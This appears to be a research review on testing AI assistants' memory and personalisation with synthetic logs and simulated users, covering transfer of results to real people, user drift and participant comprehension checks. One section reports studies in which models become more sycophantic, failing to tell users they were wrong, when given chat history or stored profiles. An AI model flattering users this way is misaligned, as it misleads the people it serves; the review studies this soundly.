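| No history | 7.7% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Another user's history | 7.5% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| The user's own history | 15.6% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| All 12 preferences, stated | 68.3% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| Only the relevant preferences, stated | 82.9% | 62.9% | 66.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models, but it achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that the oracle condition showed was possible. It scored 15.6% with the user's history and nearly half that without any history. Another user's history is a particularly good control, because those sessions came from the same generator and had the same format. They gave no benefit, so the small gains depended on having the right user's preferences.

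Retrieval found the relevant session 71.9% of the time, but an LLM judge rated the agents' behaviour as consistent with the preference in only 22.5% to 29.8% of tasks. Even when its behaviour was consistent, Gemini 3 Pro completed the task only 47.4% of the time. Many failures therefore came from ordinary trouble with websites, such as clicks that didn't work.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the model that generated the histories comes from the same family as one they tested. It is in fact the same model. They point out that it had the lowest success rate with the histories, 10.4%, so any advantage didn't produce a high score. This is weak reassurance, because it also came last in the oracle condition, at 40.8%, and seems to be worse at operating websites in general. More importantly, GPT-5 nano read the histories on behalf of all six tested models, so comparing them can't show whether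 Qwen is better at reading Qwen's histories. Shin and colleagues say that ruling out this kind of bias would require histories from several models or, ideally, from real users. They would also need to vary the model that infers the preferences.

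## Whether findings from synthetic logs hold for real people

Using several model families stops one family's habits from inflating a score, but it can't show that real users would get the same result. A finding from synthetic logs transfers if it also holds for real people. Researchers comparing assistants with and without memory might report an absolute score (the assistant with memory handles 80% of requests correctly), the size of an improvement (memory adds 5 percentage points) or a ranking (the assistant with memory is better). Some of these can transfer when others don't.

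Let S be an assistant's score in the synthetic test, R its score with real people, and b = S − R the error. For assistants A and B,

S_A − S_B = (R_A − R_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The absolute score transfers if b is close to zero. The improvement transfers if the two errors are close to each other, however large they are. The ranking transfers unless the errors differ by enough, and in the wrong direction, to outweigh the real gap. Here are some invented results for the email study:

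| | With memory | Without memory | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Synthetic test 1 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Synthetic test 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Synthetic test 3 | 51% | 53% | −2 points |

Test 1 overstates both scores by 25 points but gets the improvement exactly right. Test 2 makes the improvement six times too large but ranks the assistants correctly. Test 3 comes within 4 points of both real scores, yet it ranks the assistants in the wrong order because the real gap is small.

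*Wrong Together* (2026), which concerns simulated survey populations, recommends evaluating levels and differences separately, because several models may produce similar levels as a result of a shared error, and a difference between two groups can cancel part of that error. In conversational search, for example, the simulated user in *AutoSim* (2026) ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with rank correlations of 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 in three years of a public evaluation. But where real users found little, a simulator that relied on prompting alone overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most absolute scores were also too high in the customer-service tests by Zhou and colleagues.

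The error may not cancel when researchers test memory. If Dana states her preferences more openly than a real user would, that helps only an assistant that reads her log. Comparing it with an assistant that ignores the log would then overstate the improvement from memory.

### One writing study, run twice

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, by Gröner and Chiou, reports two nearly identical experiments in which participants edited summaries for a set audience. GPT-4o simulated the participants in the first experiment, and people took part in the second. GPT-4o wrote the summaries in both. The experiments compared two ways of learning from the edits with a baseline that ignored them. In-context learning put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries into the prompt. Rolling preferences kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated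 it after each edit. The main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the original and edited texts and is higher when the participant changes less.

In the simulation, in-context learning and rolling preferences both beat the baseline after a single edit, then stopped improving for the rest of the 20 articles. In the study with real people, each person edited 10 summaries. From the first summary to the last, BERTScore improved significantly only for rolling preferences (8 people), not for the baseline (9 people) or in-context learning (13 people). Gröner and Chiou don't trust that improvement and conclude that neither method gave people any benefit, which contradicts the simulation.

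The simulation and human results contradict each other more clearly for in-context learning than for rolling preferences. Dividing each t statistic by the square root of the sample size gives a rough effect size in standard deviations. For in-context learning, it was 0.92 in the simulation and 0.14 with people, so most of the gain disappeared. For rolling preferences, it was 1.36 in the simulation and 1.40 with people. The simulation figures cover the gain after one edit, while the human figures cover the change from first summary to last. The claim that rolling preferences didn't help therefore depends on the reasons for discounting a large effect.

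Those reasons are fairly good. All eight people in that group seemed to edit by cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The method's extra step to infer preferences made pages load more slowly. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the slower loading tired participants and drove away the more invested ones, leaving people who made little effort. BERTScore can't distinguish someone who changes nothing because the summary is good from someone who has stopped trying. It also correlated only weakly (0.37) with people's own ratings of how appropriate the summaries were.

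The study also lost many participants. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, so they analysed 30. The second exclusion should make later improvement look larger in every group, because nobody who remained could have a perfect score on the first summary. The flat results for the baseline and in-context learning are more convincing for that reason. Putting the 16 back left rolling preferences as the only method with a significant improvement. (The paper gives p = .002 for this, but its t statistic of 2.24 with 14 degrees of freedom corresponds to about .02.)

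GPT-4o also edited differently from people. For an audience of young children, its edited summaries averaged 157.3 tokens, compared with 87.6 for people's. GPT-4o's summaries were also easier to read, scoring 76.8 on a standard readability scale compared with 63.6, and had a less varied vocabulary. Some of the vocabulary difference may be due to length, since longer texts repeat more words. Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's style as both more extreme and more consistent than people's, which would explain why one example was enough to learn it. People's edits were harder to learn from. In one case, the system correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but it didn't record any lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter.

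One finding, that GPT-4o's unpersonalised summaries suited managers better than children, appeared in both experiments. In the simulation, learning from edits gave no advantage over the baseline for managers. In the other experiment, people rated the unpersonalised summaries 22.5 points higher for managers than for children on a 100-point scale.

Gröner and Chiou still recommend simulation as a quick and cheap way to compare methods and prompts before a human study. They also used it to plan their own study, cutting the number of summaries from 20 to 10 because the simulated gains had stopped so early. The shorter study could miss a gain if people's preferences take longer to infer than GPT-4o's. Simulation is safer for finding prompts that fail outright than for choosing the best method or the length of a study.

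An improvement found in simulation can hold for real people, at least in direction. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tested 19 people on problem-solving with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions and one that didn't. By the third session, working with the assistant that had memory took four fewer turns (6 instead of 10, and 4 instead of 8), in line with the simulated trend. But the participants adopted preferences similar to those in the simulation, so the study tested how people behave with assigned preferences. Gröner and Chiou assigned only an audience and let participants decide how to write for it, which gave them more room to differ from GPT-4o.

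### Rankings of personalised models

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a much larger comparison. In 2023, people from 75 countries had rated chatbot replies for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings
- the same model fine-tuned on those ratings with a separate learned representation of each person
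- a Llama model whose prompt described the person

GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographics and their statements about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the four models based on transcripts of the person's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

People preferred the individually tuned model, followed by the one tuned on pooled ratings, the standard model and the prompted one. The simulated rankings implied almost the same strength of preference for each model. Their correlation with the human results was 0.99 when GPT-4o read people's transcripts and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. Correlations across only four models are easy to overrate, but the estimates also differed from the human ones by only about 0.01, probably on a scale where the four values sum to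 1. At group level, the simulation reproduced the size of the preferences and most of their order.

The exception was that GPT-4o, when it read people's transcripts, ranked the model tuned on pooled ratings above the individually tuned one. The gap between these two in people's ratings was the smallest in the study, at 1.46 points out of 100, but it is the only one that isolates the benefit of adapting to an individual. Researchers using this simulation could correctly find that fine-tuning beats prompting but reach the wrong conclusion about whether individual tuning is worthwhile.

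The simulation was also poor at predicting individuals. Kirk and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when one of them is random. The tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the person's own ranking was 0.22 when GPT-4o read the person's transcripts and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. The tau between people's rankings and their own numerical ratings of the same models was 0.57. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model in 40.1% of trials with the transcripts and 32.3% without them, compared with 25% for guessing.

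The group results were so much better partly because some errors cancelled. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias made individual rankings less accurate without favouring any one model overall. If a team always listed its own assistant first, the same bias would favour that assistant.

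Absolute measures of the models' behaviour transferred less well. On ten-point scales, the models' replies to simulated users were 0.41 points more sycophantic (flattering or too ready to agree), 0.85 more specific and 1.25 more opinionated than their replies to people, because the simulated users talked differently. *PRISM-X* used simulated users only to talk to the models and judge them. The individual tuning used real people's past ratings throughout, so the paper doesn't test whether an assistant that learns from synthetic logs would rank the same way.

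### Real conversations and human judges

To find where assistants go wrong, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tests three steps separately: extracting information from past conversations, judging its relevance to a new request, and producing the final answer. Only the extraction test compares real logs with synthetic ones. The other two compare human judgements with those of language models.

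The real logs came from WildChat, and the synthetic ones from the CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B read each user's conversations and extracted stable attributes, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators then marked 1,983 attributes from 47 real and 30 synthetic users as accepted, uncertain or rejected. An additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations were uncertain or rejected.

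GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 of the problematic attributes by cause. More than half (53.9%) were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 20.3% lacked evidence, and 16.1% came from mistaking the content of a task for facts about the user, as when a fictional cover letter led to the claim that the user had five years of marketing experience. Dana's log would rarely cause this last error because everything she writes is about her own work. A real user might ask for help with an email on behalf of a colleague who hates mornings, and a model could wrongly attribute that dislike to the user.

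*Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the researchers' own summary from the Language Interaction Lab, goes further and says such failures "barely exist in synthetic data". The paper's counts don't support this very well. Of the 1,225 problematic attributes, 357 came from the 30 synthetic users, or about 12 per user, compared with about 18 per real user. GPT-5.4's categories combine real and synthetic users, so they don't show which errors are rare in synthetic logs.

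Some of the difference may also come from identifying users by internet address. Several people can share an address, so a WildChat "user" with contradictory attributes might be two people. The annotators' agreement was also modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.314, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison shows that the extraction model's absolute score is too high on synthetic logs. Because only one model extracted the attributes, the comparison doesn't show whether a model that does better than another on synthetic logs would also do better on real ones.

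Real users were not automatically more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart users were, on average, in the meaning of their extracted attributes:

| Dataset | Average distance between users |
|---|---|
| CUPID (synthetic) | 0.649 |
| WildChat, unfiltered (real) | 0.656 |
| PrefEval (synthetic) | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens (synthetic) | 0.706 |
| WildChat, filtered (real) | 0.737 |

Unfiltered WildChat outscored only CUPID, partly because many of its users talk about nothing but coding. The filtered version scored highest, but Zhang and colleagues built it by selecting 5,000 users who differed from one another. Its score shows that a large real dataset contains a very diverse subset, not that real users are typically more diverse than synthetic ones.

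Many extraction errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the human judgements to flag doubtful attributes, then had the extracting model revise them. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%.

**Relevance.** The researchers paired the WildChat users' attributes with 41 new requests. Three annotators and five language models judged whether each of 3,969 attributes should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most precise model, but a majority of the annotators considered only 37% of the attributes it selected relevant.

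In one example, the question was about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small model outside the group of five, classified being "a creative individual" as relevant because the answer could mention composing. After training on the human judgements, its output said that a basic definition should stay the same for everyone.

The five models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.597) more than the annotators did (0.426), and models and annotators agreed least (0.300). If a team generated a benchmark's correct answers with one model and checked them with another, it could see high agreement and miss that both models use too much of the user's history.

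In the last test, the five models wrote personalised answers using only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. The models were given the relevant attributes, whereas a real assistant would have to find them first.

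LLM judges gave higher ratings than the human annotators, with averages between 3.41 and 4.02. But a judge that inflates its ratings more than another can still order items about as well. Llama 3.3 70B gave the most inflated ratings, and they correlated with the human averages at 0.376, compared with 0.362 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average was only 3.43. Neither correlation is high, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so much of the disagreement reflects differences in taste among people.

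The annotators were not the users whose conversations the assistant had read. They could judge whether a log supported an attribute, but could only guess whether the user would want an answer to use it. The user and an annotator might disagree about whether a personalised answer was welcome or intrusive. The 54.6% is therefore an estimate of how people other than the user judge personalised answers.

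### Agreeableness with real and synthetic context

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of real and synthetic context on the same models. For the study, 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. They sent 90 queries each on average, giving about 34,000 tokens of conversation per person.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as overly agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with a student's real chats, with a short profile distilled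 from those chats, and with synthetic text of the same length as the chats. The table shows how often answers were overly agreeable without context, and the estimated change in percentage points with each type of context. "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Synthetic text | Real chats | Profile from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (ns) | +2.1 (ns) | +32.7 |
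| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (ns) | +2.8 (ns) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (ns) |

Synthetic text and real chats had similar effects on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not on GPT 5.1. A team with only the synthetic text would have concluded that a long history makes GPT 5.1 less agreeable, but there was no sign of this with the real chats. Jain and colleagues didn't test the difference between the two effects, but it is almost four times its standard error if the estimates are treated as independent. Llama 4 Scout's figures are harder to compare because it produced gibberish after 55% of the synthetic texts and 38% of the real chats, and the researchers excluded those cases.

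Adding the changes to the rates without context gives a rough ranking of the models. With synthetic text, GPT 5.1 was the least agreeable, at about 32%. With real chats, its rate was about 46%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42%. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The estimates for real chats and profiles also describe a reference group, because the regressions allowed the effect to vary with students' gender and politics. Those variations were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

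Jain and colleagues made the synthetic text by stringing together random conversations about facts and writing tasks from UltraChat, a dataset that ChatGPT generated. Unlike the history of an invented user such as Dana, these conversations contained no personal details, which makes the text a useful control for length. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe's MIT News report on the study, includes Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. But the study doesn't show whether a persona-based log would have had effects closer to those of the real chats or further from them.

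The profiles had the largest effects, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 45 points, compared with 12 for the raw chats. The prompt containing the profile also instructed the model to respond according to the user's personality, so the instruction may have mattered as much as the profile. Either way, a team that tested an assistant on raw logs and then released it with a stored profile could badly underestimate how agreeable it would be.

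In a second test, the students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views, with and without their chats as context. Adding the chats made no significant difference by itself, but the match was closer when a model had inferred the student's politics more accurately, as judged by the student. Text that wasn't about a particular person couldn't have produced this effect, and Dana's log could have done so only for participants who shared her politics.

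### Which claims the studies test

| Study | What the researchers changed | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröner and Chiou | Who edited the summaries | Size of an improvement | Mostly disappeared for one method, doubtful for the other |
| Kirk and colleagues | Who judged the models and, in one version, who talked to them | Ranking, and size of preferences across a group | Held, except that one version reversed the smallest gap |
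| Zhang and colleagues, extraction | Whose conversations the model read | Absolute score | Too high on synthetic logs |
| Zhang and colleagues, relevance and answers | Who judged | Absolute score | Models found more attributes relevant and rated answers higher |
| Jain and colleagues | What text came before the question | Size of a change | Similar for three models, different for GPT 5.1, unclear for Llama 4 Scout |

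The evidence that rankings transfer comes mainly from comparisons that changed the judge, while those that changed the log measured absolute scores and the size of a change. *PRISM-X* therefore does not prove that synthetic logs rank memory systems correctly. Testing that claim would require running several assistants on both synthetic logs and the participants' own logs, and having the participants judge the answers to their own requests, which none of these studies did.

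## When the simulated user changes between the assistants being compared

A comparison of two assistants is fair only if both serve the same kind of user. Researchers who test on real people can ensure this by assigning participants at random. With synthetic logs, whether the users match depends on whether the log is fixed or generated live.

Two versions of the email assistant would read the same fixed log of Dana's history, which neither could change. A live log records a simulated user's conversation with each assistant under test. In a live log, the assistant can influence who the user is, because its replies become part of the text from which the model simulating the user infers what Dana is like.

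### Why researchers use live logs

A fixed log can't capture the effects of an assistant's own choices. An assistant that would have asked Dana a good question and learned about Ruth gets no credit if the log records a different assistant's conversation. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used GPT-4.1 to play 20 users whose circumstances changed over time, and regularly tested what each assistant knew about the users. It then repeated the test with a fixed log of the users' conversations with GPT-4.1.

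The best of ten memory configurations in the live test ranked fourth on the fixed log, while six of eight language models had the same rank in both. The top five configurations in the live test scored within 0.03 of one another on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect memory, so some of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

Some of the difference between the assistants could also have come from the simulated users, if GPT-4.1 played them differently with different assistants. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by setting each user's circumstances and the first message of each session in advance. Annotators found the dialogue consistent with those circumstances in 99.2% of 748 checks, but the checks couldn't cover traits that the researchers never specified.

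### How one persona becomes two people

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model playing a user infers whatever traits the persona leaves out from the whole conversation. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. If the coach keeps to general advice, it may play someone less active. Lin and colleagues call this change user drift. If the less active man reports being happier, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

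A real man's fitness would be fixed before he met either coach, but the model fills in whatever the persona leaves out after processing the coach's messages. The model was also trained on text about a world in which people aren't assigned coaches at random and athletes may well seek out technical ones, so a coach's technical language is reasonable evidence that the user is an athlete. This inference helps the model predict text, but it undermines an experiment that needs the same man in both conversations.

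The randomised effect is the difference between the assistants' average ratings when the same population of users rates both. The observed effect is the difference when the model supplies its own users for each assistant. Call the assistants 1 and 0, and let μ(a, u) be the average rating that assistant a would get from the users the model plays with assistant u. Then

observed effect = randomised effect + ½[μ(1,1) − μ(1,0) + μ(0,1) − μ(0,0)]

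Each subtraction in the brackets holds the assistant fixed and compares the two groups of users, so the extra term is zero if the groups are alike. Lin and colleagues call this term selection bias.

### A false gap between equal assistants

Suppose two email assistants are equally good. Patient users rate either one 4 out of 5, and impatient users rate either one 2. Dana's persona doesn't mention patience. Assistant 1 writes relaxed, chatty replies, and the model plays a patient Dana in 70% of runs. Assistant 0 writes clipped replies, and the model plays a patient Dana in 40% of runs. The average ratings are:

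- Assistant 1: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4
- Assistant 0: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8

The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the users. In the formula, μ(1,1) and μ(0,1) are both 3.4, while μ(1,0) and μ(0,0) are both 2.8, so the selection bias is 0.6 and the randomised effect is zero. Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 100 would make the researchers more confident in the estimate of 0.6 without reducing its bias.

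Drift can also hide a real difference. If assistant 0 were better and every user rated it 0.6 higher, both assistants would average 3.4.

Patience can affect whether an assistant completes a task as well as how users rate it. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, reports that the agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, clear and patient simulated customers, and 48.1% of the time when they were impatient but otherwise the same. With the 70% and 40% mixes from the example, the same agent would appear to differ from itself by about 3 percentage points. (The test used 20 tasks chosen because the customer's persona affected them, so the usual effect is probably smaller.)

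Simulated results may also depend more on the user's personality than real results do. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of real people. Personality influenced outcomes in the simulations, but the AI agent's traits, especially its transparency, mattered more with real people.

### Checking for drift

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things the assistant could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They call these negative control outcomes. If the answers differ between the two assistants, the users differ too. The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance:

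distance = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share with assistant 1 − share with assistant 0|

For Dana's patience, this is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3, so 30% of the users in one group would have to change type for the groups to match.

A good control question must be about something the assistant couldn't change in a real person but that is related to the traits that drift. Patience is a poor choice because a bad assistant can make a real person impatient, and that would be a genuine effect. An assistant can't change a person's race, but a question about race may do little to show whether the simulated user's patience has drifted.

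Chance alone can also push the distance above zero. Lin and colleagues ran most personas 30 times in each condition and calculated a distance for each persona. If a persona didn't drift and was patient 55% of the time in both conditions, 30 runs in each would still give an average distance of about 0.10. Five runs, the number they used for one of their models, would give about 0.24.

### Adding traits to the persona

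To fix this, Lin and colleagues propose specifying more of the simulated user's traits. After the simulated user has interacted with each assistant, the researchers ask it about a trait, such as income. They pool the answers from both conditions, pick one at random, add it to the persona in both conditions, and start again. If they did this for patience across many personas, about 55% of the simulated users would be patient in each condition, and both assistants would average 3.1.

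The test used GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B and two versions of Qwen3-30B. Each model had 100 personas, except Gemini 3 Flash, which had 10 personas with five runs each. Each persona started with only an age and a sex.

In the first experiment, the simulated user read a statement arguing for or against making border enforcement a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In the other two, the user asked for a book or a film, and the assistant discussed one title over several turns, following an instruction to be positive or negative about it. The user then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it.

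Before the researchers added any traits, answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions for most models. Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey but, like GPT-OSS-20B, hardly drifted in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring context. This explanation fits the film results but not Gemma-3-4B's survey results.

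They then added up to 26 traits, two at a time. The first six were general: region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance. The other 20 were specific to the experiment. For the survey, they included trust in the federal government, and for the books and films, they included how easily other people's opinions influence the user.

In the survey, the first four traits increased drift for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. Drift fell when the researchers added religion, and fell further when they added the specific traits. Results were less consistent for conversations with an assistant. Drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. It stayed roughly flat for GPT-OSS-20B, which also often refused to answer the control questions, so its distances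 may understate the drift.

The observed effect of the statement or the assistant generally changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This is good evidence that drift had distorted the original estimates. But Lin and colleagues didn't run the experiments with people, so the settled values could still be wrong.

The distances are also imperfect measures of drift. The survey's control questions included one on the priority of dealing with terrorism, and a statement about national security could change a real person's answer to it. Added traits may also make a simulated user's answers more predictable, which would reduce the part of the distance due to chance even if the drift stayed the same.

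Lin and colleagues recommend adding only the traits that are needed, because each one may narrow the range of users. In the survey, the overall mix of users played by Gemma-4-31B changed as the researchers added more traits.

### When a longer persona doesn't help

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem in simulated shopping. When they raised a product's price, GPT-4o mini also raised the price that the simulated shopper remembered paying last time. They also compared the simulated shoppers with about 1,000 real people. The real people became less likely to buy as prices rose, whereas the simulated shoppers were most likely to buy at mid-range prices.

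Gui and Toubia then expanded each shopper's description from 14 traits to 30. The error fell at first but later grew. They suspect the model gives too much weight to anything mentioned in the prompt. For example, when the prompt included a competing product's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. If Dana's persona mentioned patience, the model might likewise give patience too much weight in her ratings.

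One recommended fix is to tell the model that the researchers set the price at random. This reduced the error for every model tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer instead of playing the customer, which may explain part of the improvement. This method would be harder to use in a live conversation, where the model has to stay in character.

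Stating that a user has no preference is a particularly weak way to hold a trait fixed. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one trait and checked whether unrelated choices stayed the same. For example, making a simulated user more willing to take risks could change the colour of phone case they chose. At most 3.6% of test cases shifted noticeably when the persona included a clear preference on the unrelated matter, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it described the user as having no preference. With long life stories, 40.5% to 71.1% of cases still shifted.

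In Ren and colleagues' study, the models often reported the lack of preference correctly even though their choices shifted. The study changed the persona, not the assistant, but it suggests that control questions may miss changes in a simulated user's behaviour. The user might describe itself identically to both assistants and still behave differently with each.

Reminding the model of its persona during the conversation may also help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested five kinds of intervention on simulated people with ADHD. All five slowed the change in behaviour over a conversation, but none stopped it. A reminder also can't restore Dana's patience if the persona didn't include it.

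### What fixing the log solves

A fixed log keeps the history the same for every assistant. If the researchers also score answers by a fixed rule, no simulated user takes part in the comparison, so user drift can't affect it. Freezing only the user's messages, as in DolphinBench, keeps the user constant, but the user's next message may not fit the assistant's last reply.

Drift can return if a model simulating Dana rates the answers. After reading her log and a chatty answer from an assistant, the model may infer from the answer that she is patient. Six weeks of history provide more information about her than a short persona would, but the researchers designed the log to reveal three habits, and it may not show how patient she is. Showing the model both answers in one prompt should help, because it then has to judge them as the same Dana. The researchers would need to randomise the order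 of the answers, as Kirk and colleagues did.

Turning the log into a persona for the simulated rater carries a different risk, because the log records how Dana reacted to one assistant. Kim and colleagues deliberately used a weak assistant to generate CUPID's logs. A model summarising one of those logs might describe the user as easily frustrated, even though the assistant caused the frustration.

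In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show how such descriptions can mislead. They trained a simulator on real shopping conversations, each paired with a description based on the whole conversation. With a new, very terse assistant, the simulator's rate of negative sentiment was 26.8%, compared with 11.9% for real users. They recommend specifying traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting frustration depend on what the assistant does. Dana should start out equally patient with both assistants, but one may still annoy her more.

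Even if the simulated user stays the same, its ratings may not match those of real people. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers gave uniformly more positive feedback than real ones. Effects estimated from simulated responses can also be too small or too large. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes using GPT-4o mini to predict how often people would click on different news headlines. Its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect measured in experiments with real readers. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) reports that models tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't correct simulated ratings by scaling them all in the same direction.

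## Checking that participants understand the preferences they are given

Real participants stay the same people whichever assistant they use, so user drift isn't a concern with them. But in the email study, they have to judge replies by Dana's preferences instead of their own. Suppose the assistant proposes 10.30 for a client call and a participant rates the reply 2 out of 5. The participant may have forgotten Dana's rule about mornings, or may remember it but rate the reply by their own preference for finishing calls by nine. A rating of 5 is also ambiguous, because a participant who never opened the log might give it just because they like late mornings.

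The meaning of a rating depends on the instructions participants receive. If researchers ask them to rate the reply as Dana would, they need to know what Dana wants, and their own tastes become a source of error. If researchers ask whether the reply suits the participants themselves, knowing Dana's rules doesn't help. A vague question, such as "How well did the assistant do?", leaves each participant to decide whose preferences count. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, participants chose the personalised storyboard 62% of the time. They had never seen the personas, so they could only answer for themselves. They often cared about the same aspects of an assistant's behaviour but wanted different things.

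### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the participant does | Example from the email study |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | States the preference | "Nothing before ten, unless it's Ruth" |
| Tracing | Points to the log entries behind it | Finds the design review Dana moved and the 8.45 meeting she accepted |
| Application | Picks the answer that fits | Chooses a reply that offers a supplier 10.30 over one that offers 9.15 |
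| Endorsement | Says whether they hold the preference personally | "I'm at my best at eight, so no" |

Comprehension, tracing and application have right answers because the researchers planted the preferences. Endorsement has none, since participants are reporting their own tastes.

A participant may be able to state Dana's rule but not trace it, perhaps because they read her announcement in week 1 and skipped the rest. They can judge whether a reply follows the rule, but not whether an assistant could have inferred it from the later entries. Another participant may trace the preference to the right entries in week 5 (the moved review, the declined invitation from finance and the early meeting with Ruth) but misunderstand it, concluding that Dana avoids large meetings.

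Participants who know the rule may still fail to apply it. One might choose a reply that offers a client 9.30 because Dana makes an effort for clients. Others will choose the correct reply without understanding the rule, for example by picking 10.30 because they hate mornings themselves. A question in which Ruth can only meet at 8.45 helps to detect this, because Dana would accept, whereas participants answering for themselves would probably ask for a later time.

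Participants can give or withhold their endorsement regardless of how they do on the other three checks. An early riser can pass all three and still find the assistant irritating. A late riser might say the rule fits them perfectly without having noticed the exception for Ruth.

A study rarely needs all four. Participants who rate replies on Dana's behalf need to understand and apply her preferences, and also to trace them if the researchers are asking whether the assistant's inferences were justified. If the researchers want to measure the participants' own satisfaction, endorsement matters most.

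### Playing someone else

Several studies have given participants an invented identity or history, but they mostly checked something other than whether participants understood the preferences that came with it. No published study seems to have given people an interaction log written by a language model, quizzed them on the preferences in it, and reported how many passed.

*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) has a similar design to the email study. MeBo is a voice assistant that helps older people record and revisit memories. Twenty people aged 66 to 78 each used it for one 90-minute session, playing Alex Mitchell, a fictional 65-year-old. They followed eight cards covering about a year of Alex's life with MeBo. The researchers had already added invented family details, a garden photograph and a wedding song to the account so that MeBo would have memories to refer to.

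Afterwards, participants rated four statements about continuity, such as whether they and MeBo had developed a shared history. The average rating was 6.24 out of 7, and no participant averaged below 5. This is good evidence that a single session can feel like part of a long relationship. But the ratings don't measure what participants knew about Alex, so a participant who had forgotten the wedding song could still have given the top rating.

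The researchers also asked participants to draw on their own memories while they played Alex. One participant described a protest against the Vietnam War and the argument at home that followed, then asked MeBo to put it in the journal. This probably made the sessions more engaging, and it suits a study of how people feel about sharing memories. In the email study, however, the planted preferences would no longer be a reliable answer key if participants added their own habits to Dana's.

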